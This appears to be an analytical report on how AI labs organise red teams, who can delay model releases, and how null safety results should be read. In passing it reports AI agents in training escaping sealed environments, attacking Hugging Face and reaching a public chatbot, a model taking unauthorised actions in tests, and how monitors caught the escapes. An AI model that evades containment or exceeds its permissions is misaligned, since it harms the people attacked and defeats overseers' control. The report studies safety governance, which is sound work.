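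The departures around this time can't show that OpenAI singled out its safety staff, because the turnover reached well beyond safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. But the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer announced their exits in the same few weeks, and a source described the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of leaders who had underperformed. The turnover can still harm safety work, because a new head of safety needs time to learn whom to trust and how to get concerns heard.

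### Google takes its testers out of DeepMind

Google had made the argument for integration two years earlier. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had also put other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety team, so even then it did not want all of this work next to the developers.

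Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, for the Russian technology site iXBT, that Google was moving specialists who assess Gemini, including for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, out of DeepMind. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* describes how, shortly before, Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took charge. The testers would therefore have to get models from a department they had left and whose leader had just changed.

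Google moved its AI safety team into global affairs, the division that deals with governments. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) noted that the move brought the team closer to Google's lobbying. It also reported internal concerns that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Blueprint for Free Speech, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some staff asked for transfers and Google refused.

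Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, made promises about the team's access, computing power, headcount and freedom to publish outside the company. These cover access, a reserved budget and publication, three of the eight things in the earlier list that a team may or may not control. The promises are sensible because a team that moves away from the developers is likely to lose these things. However, they don't change the new reporting line, and they can be as vague as OpenAI's 20% promise. Anyone on the team can check a headcount of 90, but a promise of computing power needs to state an amount, an end date and the name of the person who can overrule it.

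Access to models probably matters most. In July 2026, King said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that if a model was reaching a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She said that no model had reached that level, based on tests that Google runs throughout development. Her commitment depends on the quality of those tests, and running them throughout development requires access to unfinished models, which are probably harder for people outside the laboratory to get than a version ready for customers.

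King had a second way to influence DeepMind's decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page from before the move, lists her and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews DeepMind's research and projects. If King keeps that seat, her team may hear about new models early even though it is in another department. Otherwise, the team will depend much more on the promise of access.

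These accounts were written in the last days of August, before the transfer was due to happen. They describe a plan, some promises and the fears of the people affected. Checking whether the promises were kept would require comparing how long the testers waited for a new model before September and afterwards.

### Faults found too late and faults set aside

| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Google, September 2026 |
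|---|---|---|
| New home | Research | Global affairs |
| Distance from the developers | Shorter | Longer |
| What else the new department wants | Better models | Good relations with governments |
| What the company offered | An earlier part in model, product and launch decisions | Promises on access, computing power, headcount and publication |
| Main fear | The department that makes a model will also judge it | The team will see less and work beside lobbyists |

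People who favour integration mostly worry that a safety team will find a fault too late, while those who favour separation worry that a manager will set aside a fault the team found in time. In either case, the company releases the product with the fault. If p is the probability that the team finds a serious fault in time, and q is the probability that the company repairs it once the team has found it, the chance that the company repairs the fault before release is p × q.

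Suppose that a separate safety team finds half of the serious faults in time and the company repairs 90% of those. The company then repairs 45% of all serious faults (0.5 × 0.9). Moving the team into research might raise the share it finds to 80%, but the move helps only if the company still repairs more than about 56% of what the team finds (0.45 ÷ 0.8). If the new manager sets aside half of the findings, the company repairs only 40% of all serious faults, and customers are worse off. These figures are invented, but a company in this position could truthfully report better testing after a merger while its releases became less safe.

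Supporters of integration reasonably reply that it can also raise q. A safety leader who attends the launch meeting can answer objections on the spot, while a report from another building is easy to misread or ignore. The GPT-4o update of 2025, which OpenAI released despite some testers' unease, may be an example. Mark Chen wants safety leaders to take a direct part in such decisions, and one who did might have persuaded the others to wait.

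Separation can also raise the chance of finding a fault. Developers and testers who work together every day may come to share assumptions about what a model would never do, while an outside tester tries to make the model do it anyway. On balance, integrating the teams is probably better for finding faults early, and separating them is better for keeping a finding from being dropped when someone influential dislikes it.

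Google's move is hard to defend for either p or q. Distance from the developers will tend to lower p unless King's promises hold. For q, the new department avoids one conflict of interest because it doesn't train Gemini, but it has another because it must persuade governments that Google's models are safe. However, people who deal with regulators know how damaging a concealed fault can be, and they may take a bad result more seriously than an engineer would.

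Events at OpenAI since the merger don't show which side is right. The attack on Hugging Face came in the same month as the merger, too early to be a fair test of the new structure. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack. That allegation could support either side, because missing the signs would be a failure to find the fault, while ignoring them would be a failure to act. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models to strengthen its safeguards and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the merged structure hasn't prevented it from stopping work.

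In October David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 major launches, quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken". He complained of "perpetual sprints" and of a habit of finding problems only after release (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). Robinson had worked there for three and a half years, both before and after the merger, and his complaint is more about the company's pace than its reporting lines. If he is right, moving the safety teams again would not help much unless the pace changed too.

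### Letting one team build and another test

A laboratory can split its safety staff so that the people who design safeguards and alignment methods work next to the developers, while a second team tries to break those safeguards and methods. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a testing team there called Alignment Stress-Testing, which was to show how the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. The testers are separate from the builders, but both groups work for the same company and are still subject to its commercial interests.

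If six of the ten people in the hypothetical red team join the developers when training begins, and the other four stay outside and test the model in the last four weeks, outside testing falls from forty person-weeks to sixteen. The split is worthwhile if the six remove enough faults during training to leave the four with less to find. The four need their own manager, reserved machines and the same version of the model that the developers have. The developers should be able to respond to the testers' report, because testers also make mistakes, but not to edit it.

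OpenAI's December 2023 structure looked similar, but neither safety team had the job of checking the other. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, Safety Systems dealt with the misuse of existing models and Superalignment with the safety of future superintelligent ones. Dividing the work this way can leave nobody testing whether a safeguard works.

A laboratory could also leave safety researchers among the developers but let someone outside research decide their pay and promotion. They would see models early, as Mark Chen wants, and could report a fault without annoying the person who conducts their annual review. They might still be lenient with colleagues they see every day, so the laboratory would have to rotate them periodically, as is done with auditors.

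OpenAI could try this without relocating any staff. The leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement would stay with the developers, and Jain would report to the company's Safety and Security Committee instead of Glaese. Glaese would lose her authority over the safety teams' findings, and Jain would have to make sure she still heard about the next model before its training began.

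## How do red teams enter the release process, and who can delay a release?

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, red teams don't decide whether to release a model. They report their findings to a committee or an executive, who weighs them against the other evidence. Whether a bad result delays the release depends on how much authority that committee or executive has.

### Veto, consultation and escalation

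A person holds a veto if a release cannot go ahead without their agreement. A duty to consult is weaker, because the decision-maker must ask for someone's view but may ignore it. A right to escalate lets a tester take a finding past an unhelpful manager to someone with more authority.

Suppose a red team finds on a Wednesday that a model due out on Friday will write a working computer worm. If the team's leader has a veto, the company can't release the model until the product department convinces her that the fault is fixed. If the company only has to consult her, the model comes out on Friday unless she convinces the product department to delay it. If she has a right to escalate, she can call a board member that evening, who then has a day and a half to reach the others. Only a veto lets her stop the release without having to act before Friday.

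Boards can usually also reverse executives' decisions, but this power is of little use against a fault that the board hears about after the launch. A company can still withdraw a model that customers use online, as OpenAI did within days with its GPT-4o update, but that doesn't undo what people did with the model in the meantime.

### From finished training to release

A new model's first users are often the company's own employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (when staff use the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so red-team findings can delay its release to employees and later to the public.

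Testing also happens during the research stage. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environments where it trains new ones, reach the live internet, or contact agents they should have no contact with. It restructured those environments after the July attack on Hugging Face, and these exercises test whether the containment works.

OpenAI's safety staff report to Mia Glaese, who has run both research and safety since the July merger. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they send their assessments to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior safety staff whom the company's leaders appoint. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone he designates must hear its advice before deciding but can reject it. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decision, and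 the board can reverse it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

These rules may be changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its GPT-6 Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording doesn't require review, so someone has to choose which cases the group sees.

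Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and the criticism, and together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its mission by appointing some of its directors, are normally told afterwards.

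Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out and interprets the policy, checks whether the work has enough resources, and approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so this power of approval may not amount to a veto. Suppose each of them would wrongly accept a dangerous model one time in five. Both would accept it one time in twenty-five if they judged independently, but one time in five if the officer always deferred to Amodei. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He is senior enough to disagree with Amodei, but as a scientist he also has an interest in seeing the next model.

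An employee who suspects a breach of the policy has a right to escalate the concern. Anthropic promises at least one channel for doing so other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member.

Risk Reports are a limited check on any particular launch because Anthropic publishes them every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Employees may therefore work with a riskier model for some weeks before outsiders can read about it. However, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on reviewing models before internal deployment.

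Some of Anthropic's red-teaming runs all year. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways round the company's filters against biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to match the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such holes. It compared the two on bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and marked the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged that the system had matched the outsiders. Still, a system like this should help under a deadline, because it can start attacking a new filter on the first day.

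Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes two sets of testers at Google DeepMind. The developers test the model themselves, and a separate group runs assurance evaluations and gives the developers only the general findings. According to the report, the results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, which makes release decisions. The council therefore has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations. However, one of the council's two chairs was DeepMind's chief operating officer, who presumably also cared about the launch schedule.

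Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adds a check for models that reach a critical capability level. Before general release, the company has to write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body has to accept it. Helen King said in July that no model had reached such a level, so this check may never have delayed a release.

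Microsoft created its AI Red Team in 2018. The team's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes more than 80 operations against the company's products and models. The team is centralized, so it tests products that other departments build and must fix. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), test results for the most capable models go with a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates, who make the final decision.

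Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, which had to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The board could block a release only if it knew about it beforehand. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

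| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Safety teams and automated attackers | Internal experts, an automated system and bug bounty hunters | Developers, and testers with prompts that the developers don't see | The AI Red Team and product teams |
| Whom they report to | The head of research and safety; assessments go to the Safety Advisory Group | Assessments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Global affairs, under the September 2026 plan; results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council | Results go to product teams and, for the most capable models, to the executives for AI governance |
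| Who may delay a release | The chief executive; the Safety and Security Committee | The chief executive; the Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and the Trust | The Responsibility and Safety Council | The executives for AI governance |
| Who may overrule them | The chief executive can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse his decision | The board, as the chief executive's employer | Google's senior executives | The chief executive and the board |
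| What the company publishes | System cards, which describe a model's tests and risks | System cards and Risk Reports, with some cuts | Model cards and technical reports | An annual transparency report and notes on individual products |

None of the four companies gives its red team a veto, and only OpenAI's framework specifies who may overrule whom. The other three companies' entries in that row are based on who employs whom. An executive who overruled a safety decision at one of those three would be using ordinary authority instead of a written procedure.

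### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) worded it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the original policy set capability levels and matching safeguards, and Anthropic had to have the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

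Version 3.0, released on 24 February, replaced this promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

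In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own model, and it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

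Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors, and each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the other 59% of cases, at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, so the second promise doesn't apply, and the first doesn't either unless Anthropic has a clear lead. Even 41% is too high an estimate of how often the second promise would apply, because Anthropic would also need strong evidence about work that its competitors keep secret.

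The company can still pause if it wants to, which it clarified in April, in version 3.1, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). But this discretion helps a red team less than a promise to pause would, because a tester with a bad result can no longer point to the rule and has to persuade Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer that stopping is wise.

When Anthropic (2026) published version 3, it explained the change by saying that some of the safeguards later models would need were probably beyond any single company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it had hoped. In the new policy, it adds that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer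 do useful safety research.

Anthropic had also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

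Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that company policies can influence the law without being ironclad, because governments can more easily require safeguards that many developers already use.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

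Anthropic has dropped its pledge to stop for cases where a competitor is carrying on. The pledge mattered most in those cases, because a company loses much more by stopping when its competitors don't. But Anthropic has a good point about testing. Under a rule to pause at a threshold, someone still has to decide whether the model has reached it. The people who decided were under commercial pressure before February too, so the old rule probably protected a red team less than it appeared to.

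If Anthropic believes that no company can safely stop alone, it should favour a law that binds them all. Amodei called for such a law in November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. His proposal is close to the pledge Anthropic gave up, but it would apply to every developer.

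### What the Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained some powers since February. In April, version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust has a veto in one case. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rival models create much of the same danger anyway, both the board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report. The rule is well chosen, because a company in a race will find this argument tempting. Its weakness is that it applies only if the executives who want to go ahead acknowledge how much they are relying on the argument.

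The board only has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy, and the same was true in 2025. The Trust could object to the end of the pause pledge, but the policy gave it no power to block the change. In principle, it can object publicly, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with the Trust's own commentary.

The Trust's power to appoint directors may matter more than any of this, but the Trust was slow to use it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted in 2025 that the Trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024. Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

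### Have findings beaten deadlines?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed important work in the second half of 2026.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models close to deployment, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | The July attack on Hugging Face |
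| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent in training reached a public chatbot |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI still listed it as held back on 18 November | The model did badly in internal alignment tests |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model, and general release of some models | At least six weeks for the training | No specific incident, according to Anthropic |

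Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI announced the August pause on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026) later gave the restart date. The pause led OpenAI to add monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin. If this applied to all its training, the monitoring would use about ten weeks' worth of computing over a year, far more than OpenAI lost to the pause itself.

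GPT-6 Astra was released soon after the pause. OpenAI classified the model's cyberattack capability as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. In this case, the finding limited what customers could do with the model and perhaps delayed it a little.

OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning in September after agents breached their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It also tested its upgraded monitors on a simulation of the July attack and found that they could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the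 agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what kind of attack to look for.

OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company presents the pause as a choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Much the same problem led Anthropic to drop its pledge, although OpenAI did pause unilaterally for 11 days.

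On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. A check at that point should be easier to enforce than one just before a launch, because customers aren't yet waiting for the model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on the rules.

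The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI wrote in November that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI planned to release the model in October but dropped that date after its own tests found a fault. This is the best evidence that a safety finding has overridden a deadline at the company. OpenAI made the decision about two months after the merger, when its safety teams were inside research. That arrangement may have helped, because the department that trains the models can hold one back without first persuading another department.

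But GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy case. Businesses don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so the fault threatened sales as well as safety. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and shelving an update costs less than shelving a company's only new product. A fault that customers never notice, such as a hidden ability to help make a biological weapon, would be a harder test for a safety team that reports to research.

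The timing weakens the evidence further, because a delay is weaker evidence of a strong safety function when the company is under pressure to delay. By late September, OpenAI had already been through the Hugging Face attack and a second escape, and California had opened a formal investigation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer starts out thinking that OpenAI's safety function is equally likely to be strong or weak. After such incidents, a company with a strong function might shelve a faulty model 80% of the time, and one with a weak function 60% of the time. The decision to shelve would then raise the probability of a strong function from 50% to only 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4). In a quiet year, the figures might be 50% and 5%, and the same decision would raise the probability to 91% (0.5 ÷ 0.55).

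Outsiders also see only the findings that led to a delay, and might not know if a manager had set aside ten others in the same months. The public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't establish whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay, whether Sam Altman needed persuading, or whether the board's committee took part. If Altman already wanted to wait, the case is weak evidence of what happens when the safety staff and the chief executive disagree.

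Amodei announced the delay of Anthropic's next AI model on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had found and repaired over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

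The accounts differ on how much Anthropic is holding back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today reports that Anthropic has delayed only some of them, until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks before the delay became public.

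Anthropic was also under outside pressure. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe laboratory. The press accounts don't link the delay to a particular red-team result. It is an example of a chief executive using the freedom to pause that the policy leaves him, rather than of testers stopping a launch.

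The delay puts Anthropic's lead at risk, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead gives the company more influence over the rest of the industry. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, he says, and six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although a newly listed company's share price can move for many reasons. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the safety work by January. That would be a harder decision, because competitors will by then have had six weeks to catch up.

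## How does pre-registered research treat null results?

Outsiders who hear why a laboratory delayed a model seldom learn how many other tests found nothing. Medicine and psychology have had a similar problem for decades. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so a researcher with a null result (one that doesn't show the effect the study looked for) has a reason to keep searching the data until an effect appears. Pre-registration makes this harder because researchers record their plan before they have the results.

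### The reward for a positive result

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how preregistration usually works. Researchers post their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public website that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures from it.

Naming the main outcome before seeing the results makes a false positive less likely. Suppose researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes of a treatment that does nothing, and each outcome has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose the main outcome afterwards could therefore publish a finding 40% of the time, compared with 5% if they had to name it beforehand.

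Pre-registration doesn't oblige a journal to publish a null result. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if 100 trials split evenly between success and failure, readers would see 49 successes and 24 failures, and would conclude that the drugs work in about two-thirds of trials.

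A registered report deals with this second problem by having the journal decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. At Stage 1, reviewers read the study plan. If the question is worth asking and the study can answer it, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the results. At Stage 2, the researchers submit the finished paper, and the journal publishes it if they followed the agreed methods. They can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

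A researcher with in-principle acceptance from a journal gains nothing there by turning a null result into a positive one. But a surprising discovery still attracts more attention, and probably more job offers, than a careful null result.

### How often studies succeed once they are registered

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

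The 96% figure is hard to believe on its own. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 80% of the results would be positive. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies often have a lower chance than that. Something must therefore have kept null results out of the ordinary papers.

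The registered report format may not account for the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Researchers choose whether to use it, and they may choose it for hypotheses they doubt, such as a famous result they want to check. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that reduced bias is a plausible factor.

Parapsychology is an odd but useful test case because most scientists think there is no effect to find. *Registered reports*, a 2019 analysis of early examples of the format, found that 28.4% of the statistical tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports. Chance alone should produce about 5%. Differences in topic did not explain the gap between the two groups of papers.

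Pre-registration seems to have a smaller effect without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons in psychology. The share of positive results was 64% with pre-registration and 79% without it in one, and 48% and 66% in the other. Both included some registered reports among the pre-registered studies. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found shares of about 45% and 56%, and described the effect as negligible. This is roughly what one would expect if authors who have registered a plan still need to find a journal willing to publish the result.

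*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had registered their outcomes before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

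Most trials of this size get published whatever they find, so unpublished failures can't explain much of the change. More likely, the earlier researchers had some freedom to choose their main outcome afterwards. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers in the registered trials had been free to choose, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is almost the old rate.

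Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop. Later trials were at least as likely to use a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become much more involved in designing trials. Because registration began in 2000, nobody can use these data to separate its effect from those of other changes around that time, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop.

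On balance, there is good evidence that registration reduces false positives, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Safety research also needs registration because an AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities would often prefer to find nothing, whereas a drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect. A plan recorded beforehand should guard against either preference, but only if it includes how researchers will interpret a null result.

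### When a method fails

Safety researchers use "null result" for at least three outcomes, which call for different responses. It is sensible to drop a new method that doesn't work, to release a model with somewhat more confidence when a test finds no dangerous ability, and to run a larger study when the first was too small to tell. A company that mistakes the third outcome for the second can easily release a model because of a study that was too small.

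In 2025, Google DeepMind published a negative result on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that people can make sense of each one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the lab's interpretability team tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal signals. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

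The team didn't think the results were a good fit for a paper, so it published them as an informal post. It had previously shared a mix of early results, replications and negative findings in a Google DeepMind progress update. Reporting a failure this way takes little effort and can save other laboratories months of work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), from a parallel project, notes how few negative results researchers had published about the tool.

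*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly misled the researchers. The autoencoder's advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong, simple method to compare it with. Pre-registration could help if the plan named the strongest rival method, because a team that wants its tool to win has little reason to look for one later. Readers can learn about the failure from an informal post, but they can't verify from it how many comparisons the researchers ran before the one they reported.

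Later work supports the team's decision to cut back. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Autoencoders might still help researchers explore a model, even if they are poor at detecting harmful prompts. Google could also publish its own negative result fairly comfortably, because no product depended on it.

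### When a test finds no hazard

A dangerous-capability test that finds nothing puts a limit on how often the model fails, and the limit depends on the number of runs. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
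|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers. A red team that sees no failures in 20 runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight. If it sees none in 300 runs, it can rule out rates much above 1%. Once the model is on sale, though, a 1% failure rate would produce about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. An attacker who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

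The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble what users will do. A team that tests three hundred slightly different versions of one prompt learns a lot about that prompt but little about others. Attackers make this worse because they look for prompts that work and share them.

A bigger worry is that the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. Doing so, which researchers call elicitation, includes writing good prompts, giving the model suitable tools and using a version that rarely refuses. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task one time in ten for an expert who prompts it well, and one time in a hundred for a tester in a hurry. In 20 runs, the hurried tester has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, compared with 12% for the expert. If the hurried tester carries on to 300 runs, the bound on the success rate gets tighter, but it still applies only to the model's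 performance under hurried testing.

The UK's AI Security Institute treats underestimating a model's abilities as a priority problem. Its elicitation checklist asks researchers to establish a proper baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. A team could also run its test on a model known to have the ability in question. If the test fails to detect the ability there, a null result on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

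Pre-registration can't fix weak elicitation and might even protect it, because a manager who wants a clean result could approve a plan with poor prompts and few tools, and the team could then follow it faithfully. The plan needs a minimum standard for elicitation, and preferably a reviewer who doesn't report to the product department.

### When a study is too small to tell

A small study often misses a real effect, so "no significant difference" in an ordinary significance test doesn't establish "no difference", though many people read it that way. An equivalence test is better suited to showing that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether their data rule out an effect of that size.

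Suppose a laboratory decides that a model would matter for biological risk if it at least doubled a beginner's chance of success. One study finds that the ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it is between 0.8 and 1.5. Another finds a range of 0.3 to 4. Both ranges include 1, so neither study found a significant difference. But the first study rules out a doubling, while the second is consistent with even a tripling.

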